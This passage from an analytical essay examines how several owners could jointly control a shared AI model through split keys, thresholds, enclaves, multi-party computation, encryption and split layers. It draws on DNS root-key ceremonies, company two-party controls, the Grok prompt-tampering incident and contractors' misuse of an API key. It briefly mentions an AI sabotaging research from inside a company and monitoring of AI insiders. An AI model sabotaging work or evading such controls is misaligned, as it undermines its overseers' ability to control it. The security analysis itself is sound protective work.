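If the eight smaller founders have equal stakes, six of them hold just over 11 per cent of the equity. These six could lose a vote but still unlock the weights and run the model in the data centres outside the United States, which would have half of the project's computing capacity. Under the earlier condition on seizure, when stakes are unequal, a group entitled to a fraction s of the surplus gains by seizing it unless that destroys at least 1 − s of the value. Seizure would therefore have to destroy about 89 per cent of the value before the six had nothing to gain from it.

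There is a case for letting the six other founders act without the United States, since the split key is meant to guard against it. If the US government took over the data centres on its territory, the other founders could carry on elsewhere with a working key. But this is an emergency power, and a charter should say so and include some test of what counts as an emergency. Otherwise the United States would have a veto that its partners could ignore whenever they liked.

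Founders who want to enforce the US veto through the key can adapt the two-part lock described earlier. If the key is again 5, they can split it into 9 and 13, which add up to 5 modulo 17. The United States holds the 9, and the other eight founders share the 13 so that any five of them can recover it. Opening the file therefore takes at least six founders, including the United States. The other eight together can recover the 13, but they still learn nothing about the key.

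This lock enforces the veto and the count of founders, but not the two-thirds vote. To enforce that too, the founders can replace the 9 held by the United States with a number divided according to votes, as in the weighted scheme described earlier. Any group that can open the file then holds at least two-thirds of the votes. If profits follow votes, every such group is entitled to at least two-thirds of the surplus, so a loss of one-third is enough to deter them all.

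The simpler lock makes the United States a single point of failure. At the rate of 0.1 used above, the chance of a lock-out rises from 0.8 per cent to about 10 per cent. If every founder divides its part among three officials, the chance falls to about 3 per cent, and nearly all of that remaining risk comes from two of the three US officials being missing. The United States would benefit from using more than three officials.

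The founders also have to decide whether the threshold is two-thirds of the voting equity or two-thirds of all equity. In Forethought's plan, votes follow equity, but companies that buy equity get no vote. If companies bought all of the 23 per cent on offer, voting members would hold the other 77 per cent. The US stake would be 67.5 per cent of that, so the US could meet a threshold based on voting equity by itself. If the threshold were based on all equity, the nine founders' combined 67 per cent would barely meet it, so without support from other countries every founder would have to agree.

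Under the draft treaty, which leaves out the requirement for six founders, the first way of counting could let the United States make major decisions alone, though it would still need five other founders to unlock the weights. The lock would then protect the smaller founders better than the treaty would. It would be safer to define the voting base in the charter, build the lock from the same definition, and update both whenever a stake changes hands.

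### Starting, stopping and changing

The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistaken decision would do and whether anyone could undo it. Publishing a model's weights should require a high threshold because nobody can recall them afterward. If key-holders need to divide their shares internally to make that threshold practical, the extra work is worth it for something they will do rarely. There is a case for letting a smaller group stop a model, because a mistaken stop wastes time and money but the owners can usually start the model again, whereas a failure to stop a dangerous model may be impossible to repair.

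Using a kill switch should still require more than one person. If any founder in Forethought's plan could use the switches alone, a spy who wanted to shut the project down would have to compromise only one of the nine, and the chance of that is 0.61 at the rate assumed above. Requiring two founders reduces the chance to 0.23, three to 0.05 and four to 0.008. A switch that only pauses the chips can reasonably require fewer founders than one that destroys them.

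A project that uses different thresholds for starting and stopping a model also has to avoid contradictory orders. If any six of nine founders can start a model and any three can stop it, three founders could stop it, the other six could restart it, and the three could stop it again. To prevent this, the two thresholds must add up to more than the number of founders. Any group large enough to start the model then shares at least one member with any group large enough to stop it, so both orders can be valid only if somebody signs both. With nine founders, a starting threshold of six goes with a stopping threshold of four, and a starting threshold of seven goes with three. In each case, the stopping threshold equals the smallest number of founders who could have prevented the start by refusing to sign.

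Lowering a threshold should take at least as many approvals as the threshold itself. If unlocking the weights takes six of nine founders but five can lower that threshold, those five could lower it and then unlock the weights. A divided key prevents this automatically, since five founders can't reshare a key that needs six. If a machine instead checks separate signatures against a list, the founders also have to protect the list.

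Letting a small group add safeguards to the AI's behaviour rules, but requiring a large group to remove them, works for a simple ban. However, many restrictions fall more heavily on some owners than others. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, give the example of a voting bloc that passes a rule to slow down the type of chip or model that a rival state mainly uses. For this reason, they expect major states to insist on a veto. They also see why a state might accept a supermajority rule, since it can restrain a state that becomes too powerful, and no state knows in advance whether it will be that one.

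### Who gains from deadlock

When a decision needs six of nine founders and no six agree, the outcome depends on the default. If the AI stops unless six founders renew its permission to run, four can shut it down by refusing. If it keeps running until six founders order it to stop, four can keep it running by refusing.

If the AI stays locked when the founders fail to agree, those who depend on it least have the advantage. They can withhold their signatures until the others offer money, a larger share of the computing capacity or a change of policy. The United States, with more than half of the profits in Forethought's plan, would lose most from each day of lock-out and so would have the most reason to give in. If the AI instead keeps running, the advantage goes to whoever is content with the present arrangement. Often that will be the host, which can let negotiations drag on while the model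 runs in its data centres.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a compromise for AI chips that obey jointly signed rules. All approvers must sign a change, but a majority can extend the existing rules for a limited time, and the chips lock only if the rules expire. A single approver therefore can't threaten to lock the chips, but two out of three still could, by refusing an extension unless the third meets their demands. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that some parties may want this kind of leverage, because it could force the others to share the benefits or take more care over safety.

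Aarne and Petrie also consider having the chips revert to a restricted set of uses, instead of shutting down, when permission expires. A project could apply the same idea by letting a model continue work that the founders had already approved, such as hospital services, while blocking new training. A deadlock would then harm the public less, but it would still put pressure on anyone racing to build the next model. Aarne and Petrie think such a fallback would be very hard to implement in early versions of their chips.

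Each method of control comes with its own default for a deadlock. If the key is divided, stored weights stay locked until enough holders cooperate. A running model keeps going until somebody turns it off, unless its hardware needs regular permission. Requiring regular permission, however, can lead to accidental lock-outs. If nine founders had to renew permission every month with a threshold of six, and absences in each month were independent, the chance of at least one accidental lock-out in a year would be about 10 per cent. At a threshold of eight, it would be about 95 per cent.

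### The internet's root key

The operators of the internet's root key have kept it locked by default since 2010. Computers use the Domain Name System to find the address behind a name such as a website's, and digital signatures let them check that the answers are genuine. The root key is at the top of the chain of keys used to verify those signatures. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, operates the key under the name IANA. Signatures made with the root key are valid for at most 21 days, so the operators have to keep producing new ones.

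IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets separate thresholds for using the root key and for recovering it. The key is kept inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs without revealing the key. Three of seven volunteers called Crypto Officers must be present to activate the device. Backup copies of the root key are encrypted under another key, and recovering that second key requires shares from five of seven volunteers. Members of both groups must come from organisations separate from ICANN and from Verisign, the company that signs the rest of the root records. In a presentation on the key ceremonies, Ondřej Filip counts two groups of seven Crypto Officers, one for each coast of the United States, and seven recovery holders.

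A threshold of three of seven suits routine use, and five of seven suits recovery. The officers meet four times a year, so their threshold has to allow for missed flights. If each officer has a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable, the chance that fewer than three of seven are available is about 0.02 per cent. With a threshold of five, the chance of having too few people is about 2.6 per cent, which is easier to accept for a recovery that may never happen. The higher threshold gives better protection against theft. If a spy has a 10 per cent chance of compromising each holder, the chance of compromising at least three is about 2.6 per cent, and the chance of compromising at least five is about 0.02 per cent. The lower threshold is tolerable for routine use because the officers work on camera in a guarded room, with a device that the key never leaves. Their smartcards all have the same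 PIN, 11223344, which is printed in the policy, so the protection comes from custody of the cards.

The owners of an AI could draw the same distinction between using a model under supervision and recovering its weights in a form they could load elsewhere. They could also copy the yearly inventory, in which each recovery holder must prove they still have their shares. A similar check might have alerted the IACR to its lost key before the vote.

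The ceremonies have also supported planned changes to the key. A replacement began signing on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN reported that the switch had gone as planned, although it was investigating reports of some affected systems. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, the next step is to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

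Unplanned events have been harder to handle. Davies recounts in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* that a safe failed to open the day before a ceremony in February 2020, and that drilling through its lock took about 20 hours over two days. Then the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. The operator considered using their credentials without them, either by having them send their keys or by drilling open their deposit boxes. In an email discussion of the plans, Myasoedov (2020) objected that using the credentials without the officers present would shatter confidence in the whole model.

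Four of the volunteers handed their credentials to IANA staff, who stood in for them at the April ceremony while the volunteers took part remotely. The ceremony also produced signatures for three quarters, up to early 2021, instead of the usual one, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020). The arrangement kept the internet's signatures valid, but it gave the operator's own employees enough credentials to use the key, with cameras and outside observers as the remaining safeguards.

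IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) still tells staff to film the event and drill the deposit boxes if the officers can't attend, the signatures are about to expire, and there is no other way in. If staff can't reach the buildings either, they can create a temporary root key elsewhere. The boxes are in the operator's own buildings, so the three-of-seven rule depends on the operator's restraint as well as the officers' consent.

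This arrangement makes sense for the internet, where a missed deadline could disrupt service for many people and the public can watch what the operator does. For a shared AI, the same emergency procedure would let the host bypass the threshold. The owners would have to keep their credentials outside the host's territory and prepare for emergencies with spare credential holders, permissions that last longer, or a fallback mode. Even then, a deadlock could last until someone changed their mind.

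## What multi-party approval do AI companies use now?

AI companies guard their weights by requiring an employee who wants access to get a colleague's approval. The internet's root key has a more complex arrangement, in which most of the volunteers who guard it work for organisations other than the one that uses the key.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the main measures from more than 100 new security controls, including "two-party control" over access to model weights, an idea the company traces to its July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security*.

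### One request for the weights

Suppose an engineer needs to open a model's weights to find a fault. Anthropic's descriptions imply roughly these steps:

1. The engineer starts without access. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic intended to remove permanent, high-level access to weights and to give researchers tools that don't expose the weights directly.
2. She asks for access and proves who she is with a physical security key, a small device that a thief who had only her password would lack.
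3. She writes a justification.
4. A second person authorises the request at the time she makes it.
5. The system grants access for a limited period, after which the permission expires automatically.

The 2024 plan condensed this to "hardware authentication device prompt, justification and employee approval".

Other controls limit what the engineer could copy once she has access. Anthropic restricts how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights, although in May 2025 it called these limits preliminary. If the limit were one megabyte per second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days, which would give the security team time to notice. The 2024 plan also included fake weights as bait for intruders.

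The second approval is a real obstacle to an outsider who has taken over one employee's account, but a weaker one to an employee with a willing colleague. In key-sharing terms, this is a two-of-n rule. If 20 people can take part, any two could open the weights, and 19 would have to refuse to prevent it.

An insider who needs only one accomplice can also choose whom to approach. If each of 19 colleagues has an independent 10 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would agree is 86 per cent. At 1 per cent each, it is still 17 per cent. In practice the insider can't ask all 19, because anyone who refuses may report the request. So the rule works mainly by making a theft risky to organise, and it works less well if the request looks routine or comes from the approver's boss.

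### Who runs the lock?

Two-party control, as Anthropic describes it, grants permissions and doesn't combine shares of a key. As with other software controls, whoever maintains the code, keeps the list of approvers or restores access after a failure might therefore be able to bypass the second approval.

Anthropic also requires additional reviews for some changes to the code that holds weights and security infrastructure, makes programmers sign their changes cryptographically, and assigns critical parts of the code to particular teams. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. These measures make it harder for one programmer to weaken the controls unnoticed, but the reviewers are again the company's own staff and AI. In May 2025, Anthropic still listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as unfinished work.

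Management can also remove the lock openly. Anthropic reserved the right to turn off the ASL-3 measures for a model that turned out not to need them. This is sensible for a company deciding how much security its own product needs, but if several parties owned the model, whoever controlled management would decide whether the other owners' protection stayed in place.

Anthropic's weights are also stored on other companies' machines. Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people and approval for access when they deploy models, but a cloud provider still has physical access to its own hardware.

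### The insiders outside the standard

ASL-3 is meant to protect against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and what Anthropic calls basic insiders, who have no permanent or temporary access to systems that process the weights. It doesn't cover sophisticated insiders, who have permanent access or can request temporary access, as the engineer in the example above can. Two-party control might well stop someone like that engineer, but Anthropic doesn't promise that its security as a whole will.

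Anthropic narrowed the standard on 14 May 2025, the same month it first applied it. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company explains the change in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary framework that the standard comes from, by describing the two threats it was trying to prevent. One was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to develop weapons. They are more likely to get such a model by getting around the public version's safeguards than through theft, and only a few employees could steal the weights, so those employees add little to the risk. The other threat was an AI sabotaging research from inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

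That reasoning is plausible for the harms Anthropic was considering, but it doesn't apply to a shared AI. The co-owners mainly fear that a few well-placed people will take the model once, and the standard doesn't cover those people.

### Up to and including the chief executive

Anthropic has since written about insiders in much stronger terms, mostly as advice to the whole industry. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for every leading developer. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own, because a company that paused alone might be overtaken by less careful competitors.

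The strongest recommendation is that a developer should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access couldn't use its AI to cause a catastrophe. This applies once AI can replace a company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or dramatically speeds up AI progress. Anthropic expects meeting the recommendation to require controls or monitoring that restrict the most privileged engineers and employees "up to and including the company's CEO". Forethought asked for something similar in *AI-Enabled Coups*.

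Anthropic's own plan for the same stage relies on an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company would keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. As of 19 October 2026, Anthropic aimed to establish this by 1 January 2027, though the goals on its roadmap can change. It thought AI might automate research on the scale described as soon as early 2027. Records help people detect and investigate a theft, whereas requiring a second approval can prevent it. If a chief executive is the suspect, the people who read the alerts will need the power to act against their own employer.

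Critics doubt that the policy binds Anthropic to much. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the recommendation about chief executives but argued that outsiders have to trust the company because it can change the contents at any time. The policy's history supports this argument. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 replaced that approach in February 2026, and Anthropic had amended the new policy four times by July.

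The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes to it, and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, but the trust cannot veto changes to the policy.

The trust does have a veto in one narrower case. Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as risky, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. Like the two-part rule in Forethought's plan, this requires two separate bodies to agree. But it is a promise that no cryptographic key enforces, and the board could remove it after consulting the trust.

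### Other companies and RAND's levels

OpenAI described a similar system in June 2024. Employees needed approval from several people to reach storage that contained model weights, and their permissions expired unless renewed. Under Meta's framework of February 2025, only a core research team could access a model that Meta judged high-risk. This rule limits who can reach the weights but doesn't set how many people must approve each access.

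Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 instead pointed to a scale developed by RAND, an American research organisation, and recommended levels two to four for different dangerous capabilities. Anthropic uses the same scale in its industry-wide recommendations, where it suggests security roughly in line with level four for the most capable models. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights defines the five levels by the attackers a company could probably stop:

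| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers |

RAND also recommends keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can access them. Reducing access would make it harder for an insider to find an accomplice, since the insider might have only four colleagues to approach instead of 19.

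However, the scale is based on the assumption that the developer is the victim. An AI company could reach level five and still exclude its partners, because its management would be using its own systems as intended. In its recommendations, Anthropic makes a similar assumption about rivals, suggesting that developers bound by a credible safety regime needn't treat one another as threats to their weights. The owners of a shared AI would adopt threshold cryptography to avoid relying on that assumption.

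### The change to Grok

An insider can also change what an AI does without touching its weights. On 14 May 2025, the chatbot Grok began replying to unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Its developer, xAI, said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each user's message, so editing a few lines can change every answer.

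xAI already had a review process for such changes, and said that whoever made this one had circumvented it. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review. In a similar incident three months earlier, according to one of xAI's founders, an employee changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation.

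The last of xAI's promises is the most relevant here. A server that rejected any prompt without enough valid signatures would be a stronger check than an instruction to staff, at least against people who couldn't reprogram the server. Publishing the prompts also helps, because outsiders can compare the text with the bot's behaviour, but only after the change.

The mistake was easy to spot because Grok kept bringing up the same subject. A subtler edit, such as an instruction to favour one owner in commercial advice, could have lasted much longer.

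People can also misuse a model without changing anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential for sending requests to Anthropic's models, and used the models for work they hadn't been assigned. One of these models, Mythos Preview, was among Anthropic's most capable at the time and was exposed for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology. An outsider told Anthropic about the contractors in April 2026, and the company contained the problem within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights. Two-party control over the weights didn't prevent the misuse because the contractors didn't need the weights to use the models.

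### From two employees to six owners

Requiring more signatures wouldn't by itself turn two-party control into supermajority control, because the signers could all work for the majority owner. Each owner would have to appoint its own approvers, and the company would have to lose the power to change the list. Unless the charter of MacAskill's project counted security policy as a major decision, the United States could use its simple majority to reduce the number of approvals required or add its own officials to the list.

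Outside approvers would also struggle with the number of requests. If engineers needed the weights 30 times a day and each request required approval from six of nine founders, the founders' representatives would have to give a total of 180 approvals a day, and they would soon be approving requests without reading them.

Owners could avoid this by making direct access rare. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Previous goals* listed candidates for ambitious security research, including continuous vetting of people in high-risk roles and a trial in which staff would do all their work with models, even training, through controlled interfaces instead of handling raw weights. By April the company had chosen two other projects, a small-scale trial of working under extreme security and a way to check which weights had produced an output. If controlled interfaces proved workable, engineers could do their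 daily work under two-party control, and the owners could keep a six-of-nine rule for the few times somebody needed the weights themselves.

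## Can the weights stay locked while the model is running?

A divided key protects the weights only in storage, because chips can't compute with an ordinary encrypted file. When six of nine founders approve a run, some machine has to decrypt the weights, and whoever controls that machine can copy them. At ten gigabytes a second, copying a one-terabyte model takes less than two minutes. The copy will still run even if the founders then reshare the key, raise the threshold or refuse every later request.

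One approval can therefore become permanent access, and the risk builds up with every run. If each weekly run carried an independent 1 per cent chance that somebody copied the weights, the chance of at least one copy within a year would be about 41 per cent, even if the key-holders approved only proper runs.

### Releasing the key to a sealed part of a chip

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is part of a processor meant to keep its code and data secret even from the machine's owner. The chip can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code the enclave is running. Together these let the founders give the key to a particular program instead of to the host.

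Two published designs supply most of the pieces. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the enclave creates its own key pair and puts the public key in its attestation, and a developer checks the attestation before encrypting a model with that key. *EigenAI* (2026) adds a threshold. It divides a private key among several servers, each of which releases its share only to an enclave that passes attestation. EigenAI uses this to repeat a model's computations and check the results, not to lock weights, but a shared AI could follow the same steps:

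1. The founders approve the program that will run the model and record its fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The host starts the program in an enclave, which generates a temporary key pair and keeps the private key inside.
3. The chip signs an attestation containing the program's fingerprint and the temporary public key.
4. Each founder checks the chip's signature and the fingerprint. Those who consent encrypt their share of the weights key with the temporary public key, so the host can deliver the shares but can't read them.
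5. Once six shares arrive, the enclave rebuilds the weights key in its memory, decrypts the weights and starts answering questions.
6. When the permission expires, the enclave erases the key and the weights, unless six founders have signed an extension.

Expiry by date requires a clock that the host can't tamper with. Alternatively, the founders could approve a fixed number of answers, which the enclave can count itself. If the host restarts the machine to reset the count, the enclave loses the key and needs the shares again.

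A service running on hundreds of machines would restart some of them every day, and no government will want an official on call to check each attestation. Each founder would probably run a server that checks them automatically, as EigenAI's key servers do. The founders would then vote on which program to approve, and their servers would release shares to any enclave running it. Requiring a supermajority for that vote makes sense because the program determines who can use the model and whether anyone can export the weights. But an attestation only identifies the program, so if the founders approve one with a flaw that lets an operator extract the weights, the weights can leak even though every attestation is valid.

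The founders also have to trust the host and the chipmaker to some extent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) explains that enclaves are designed to resist hostile software, not someone with physical access to the chip, so the data centre's operator has to guard the hardware. Researchers have broken enclaves with both software and physical attacks. A manufacturer working with a spy agency could also issue valid attestations for a fake enclave. In Forethought's plan, both risks involve the United States, which would host half of the computing capacity and is home to the main suppliers of this technology, Nvidia and Intel. A founder that sent its share to a fake enclave would give it to the party it most wanted to restrain.

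### What an enclave costs

Allen and colleagues put the slowdown at under 7 per cent for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found a slowdown of less than 10 per cent for a 7-billion-weight model on an Nvidia H100. But Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured a throughput loss of 11.5 to 20.2 per cent on the same type of chip under heavy load. At a steady rate of requests, their larger model slowed more than the smaller one, so the slowdown doesn't always shrink as models grow.

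Software seems to explain much of the disagreement. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models on one machine with the protection on and off. The chips' arithmetic ran at almost full speed, but communication was slower because the system encrypts it. Sending one instruction to a chip took about 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5. Standard software, which sends many small instructions, lost 30 to 40 per cent of its speed. When they bundled the instructions and made other adjustments, the loss fell to between 1 and 3 per cent, including for a model of 229 billion weights spread over four or eight chips.

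Both work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure, and they measured only how much the protection reduces performance, not whether it keeps the weights secure. Even a 20 per cent loss would be a small sacrifice for control over the weights. Their machine's eight chips together have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, so a one-terabyte model would fit in a single server.

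Training in enclaves had an overhead of 10 to 13 per cent in the same tests, with models of about 41 and 43 billion weights on eight chips. Protection during training matters because a divided key is of little use if whoever ran the training cluster kept an unencrypted copy of the weights. The tests don't show the overhead for a training run across thousands of machines, since Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers.

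Several companies already sell inference in enclaves, and AI developers are interested in using it for their own weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) sets out design principles and security risks for such systems. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, presents the approach as a way to protect both model weights and users' data. Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer called confidential computing "the control that protects the control" in the abstract of a conference talk (Clinton, 2026). These uses generally protect customers' data or a single developer's weights. To serve several owners, a system would mainly need to add a rule that the key is released only when a threshold of them agree.

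### Running the model on divided weights

Multi-party computation (MPC) would remove the need to trust a chip. Several parties each hold a share of every weight and compute the model's answer together, without any machine holding the whole model. Owners who wanted to stop the AI could stop taking part, and the others would have no copy of the model to run.

Running a model mostly means multiplying numbers by weights, and some of this is easy to do while the weights stay split between owners. Suppose two owners split a weight of 5 into shares of 12 and 10, which add up to 5 modulo 17. To multiply the weight by a number they both know, say 3, each owner multiplies their own share by 3. Modulo 17, they get 2 and 13, which add up to 15, the product of 5 and 3.

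After the model's first layer, however, the weight's partner in the multiplication is secret too. Suppose it is again 3, but now divided between the owners. They can use three numbers prepared in advance, two of them random and the third their product, such as 4, 7 and 11 (28 modulo 17). These are also divided, so neither owner knows them. The owners then:

- reveal the differences 5 − 4 = 1 and 3 − 7 = 13, which give nothing away because the 4 and the 7 were random;
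- combine them with the prepared numbers as 11 + 1·7 + 13·4 + 1·13 = 83, which is 15 modulo 17.

Each owner can compute a share of that sum from the pieces they hold, so neither learns the 5, the 3 or the 15. But they had to exchange messages, and each multiplication needs new prepared numbers. A model does billions of multiplications for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. More complex steps, such as turning scores into proportions, need several rounds of messages and account for most of the overhead.

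*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems for running models on divided or encrypted data. It projects published results for models of 7 to 13 billion weights to larger models. The table gives the time and the data exchanged per token for three MPC systems, the last of which also uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data.

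| System | Parties | Measured, 7–13 billion weights | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two and a dealer | 23–38 seconds, 12–19 GB | 115 seconds, 58 GB | 384 seconds, 188 GB |
| PUMA | Three | 164 seconds, 2.1 GB | 27 minutes, 21 GB | 2.6 hours, 119 GB |
| BumbleBee | Two | 832 seconds, 5.6 GB | 2.3 hours, 18 GB | 13 hours, 43 GB |

A 70-billion-weight model run normally produces a token in tens of milliseconds. With PUMA's method, a 500-token answer from a 405-billion-weight model would take about 54 days. SIGMA looks faster partly because its times exclude preparation, in which a dealer creates 255 to 419 gigabytes of single-use keys for each query. At 70 billion weights, these keys would take up about 1.4 terabytes, more than many models' weights do.

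The measurements are a few years old, and the methods are improving. *FuseFSS* (2026) cut the time to run BERT-large, a model with about a third of a billion weights, from 4 seconds with SIGMA to 3, and the size of the keys from 49 gigabytes to 37. But *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that most tests still stop at models of about this size. Das and colleagues found that the largest model run with conventional methods had stayed at 13 billion weights since 2024.

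Even a fast version might not suit owners who distrust one another. Of the 62 systems, 55 assume that every party follows the protocol and only tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees, but a founder willing to seize the AI might well cheat. The number of parties who can safely collude also depends on the protocol. *LRD-MPC* (2026) describes a three-party protocol that is safe only if no more than one party is compromised, so any two could recover the secret. It also describes an n-party protocol that is safe unless all n are compromised. If nine founders used the n-party protocol and all nine had to stay online, any one of them could stop the AI, which is a stronger veto than a six-of-nine charter gives them.

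### Running the model on encrypted weights

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a machine compute on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer without the key. The published values used earlier to check shares have a weak version of this property. Multiplying g⁵ by g³ gives g⁸, so a person who can't read the exponents can still add them. FHE allows both addition and multiplication, which is enough to approximate everything a language model does. In the version most used for AI, each multiplication reduces how many more can be done on the result, and a slow operation called bootstrapping restores that capacity.

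FHE became much faster during 2026. In September, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) introduced Themis, which processed an encrypted 128-token prompt in about 366 seconds on one H100. An earlier system had needed 1,652 seconds. Two months later, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported in *TurboFHE* that the same model and prompt length took 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. These times cover only reading the prompt. *Cachemir* (2026) addresses the next step, generating text. For a model of 405 billion weights, Das and colleagues project that an older FHE system would take 44 minutes per token when handling 32 requests together, and about 23 hours when handling one.

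Most of this research protects the user's prompt from the company that runs the model. In *Cerium* (2025), which spreads the encrypted computation across several chips, the user encrypts the prompt but the server holds the weights unencrypted. A shared AI instead needs its weights encrypted so that the host can't read them. *FAME* (2025) encrypts both of the tables of numbers that it multiplies, but it speeds up only that operation and doesn't run a complete language model. Encrypting the weights as well as the prompt would require more computation because, according to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026), multiplying two encrypted numbers takes much more work than the other basic operations.

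If FHE became practical for encrypted weights, the founders could keep the decryption key in shares and jointly decrypt each answer, so a refusal would take effect at once. Before decrypting, they would have to check that they really had an answer, because a host could disguise a piece of the encrypted weights as one. Ordinary threshold decryption defends against similarly disguised requests by rejecting any encrypted message that someone has altered. But FHE works by altering encrypted messages, so the founders would need some other proof that the host had run the model honestly.

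### Giving each owner a different part of the model

A language model is a stack of layers, each passing its results to the next. Each owner could run a block of consecutive layers on their own machines. Every block runs at normal speed on unencrypted weights, so the main delay is sending results between owners. Petals, a system that divides models this way among volunteers, has reached 6 tokens a second with a model of 70 billion weights.

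Petals doesn't stop a participant from collecting the blocks. Someone could join, copy one block, leave, and come back under another name for the next. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Pluralis Research, proposes changing the blocks continually so that copies made at different times don't fit together.

Suppose a model has only two weights. The first block multiplies its input by 6 and the second multiplies the result by 2, so the model multiplies by 12. The owners pick a random number, say 3, multiply the first weight by it and divide the second by it. The weights become 18 and 2/3, and the model still multiplies by 12. Later they do the same with 5, and the weights become 90 and 2/15. A thief who copied the first block before this later change and the second block after it would have 18 and 2/15, a model that multiplies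 by 2.4 instead of 12. In a real model, the random numbers are large matrices, and the owners discard them after use.

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 such changes to models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights without noticeably affecting their output. Making a change every 30 seconds added about 3 per cent to the time per answer and 10 per cent to the memory needed. They then simulated a theft by joining mismatched blocks of the larger model and training the result until it worked. Reaching a set level of performance took at least 60 per cent of the computation needed to get there by training a model from scratch.

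The thief has a shortcut if the same question passes through the model before and after a change. With an input of 1, the first block sends on 18 before the change and 90 after it, which reveals the missing factor of 5. In a real model, the thief would need many such pairs of results. Long and colleagues consider this impractical and easy to defend against. However, they ran all their tests on a single machine, and their protection relies on most participants being honest.

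They also assume that an attacker controls only a tiny fraction of the machines. By their estimate, the chance of collecting a matching set is roughly (T − 2)(3pR)^S, where T is the number of changes, p is the attacker's fraction of the machines, R is the number of copies of each block and S is the number of blocks. If the attacker controls a thousandth of the machines, and there are ten blocks with ten copies each, the chance over a million changes (about a year) is less than one in a billion. If the attacker is one of nine equal owners and each block has three copies, 3pR equals 1 and the estimate gives no assurance of security. The owners could fix this by assigning each member permanently to particular blocks, which is easier when everyone knows who the members are.

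Permanent blocks don't stop collusion, however. If each founder holds one of nine blocks, any founder can stop the model from running. To let any six founders run it without the other three, the owners have to duplicate the blocks. Each block needs at least four holders, or three absences could remove every copy. Every group of five founders must also lack some block, as with the locks on the scientists' cabinet. The model therefore needs 126 blocks, and each founder stores 56 of them, or 44 per cent of the model if the blocks are the same size.

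But any five founders would then be missing just one block out of 126. They would have more than 99 per cent of the model, whereas in Shamir's scheme five shares out of a required six reveal nothing. They would also have seen the missing block's inputs and outputs, so they could probably train a replacement for a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. Dividing the layers therefore protects well against a small participant but poorly against a coalition just short of the threshold.

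Das and colleagues note that other schemes that split or shuffle a model without strong cryptography have suffered severe attacks, including one that recovered the weights. Long and colleagues warn that if nobody can assemble a model, nobody can fully inspect it or switch it off by deleting the weights. Co-owners would then also need everyone's cooperation for safety testing.

### Models that need permission to work

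The owners could try to build a model that is useless without their permission, instead of hiding the weights. The host can replace any program that checks signatures, so the model itself has to depend on the permission.

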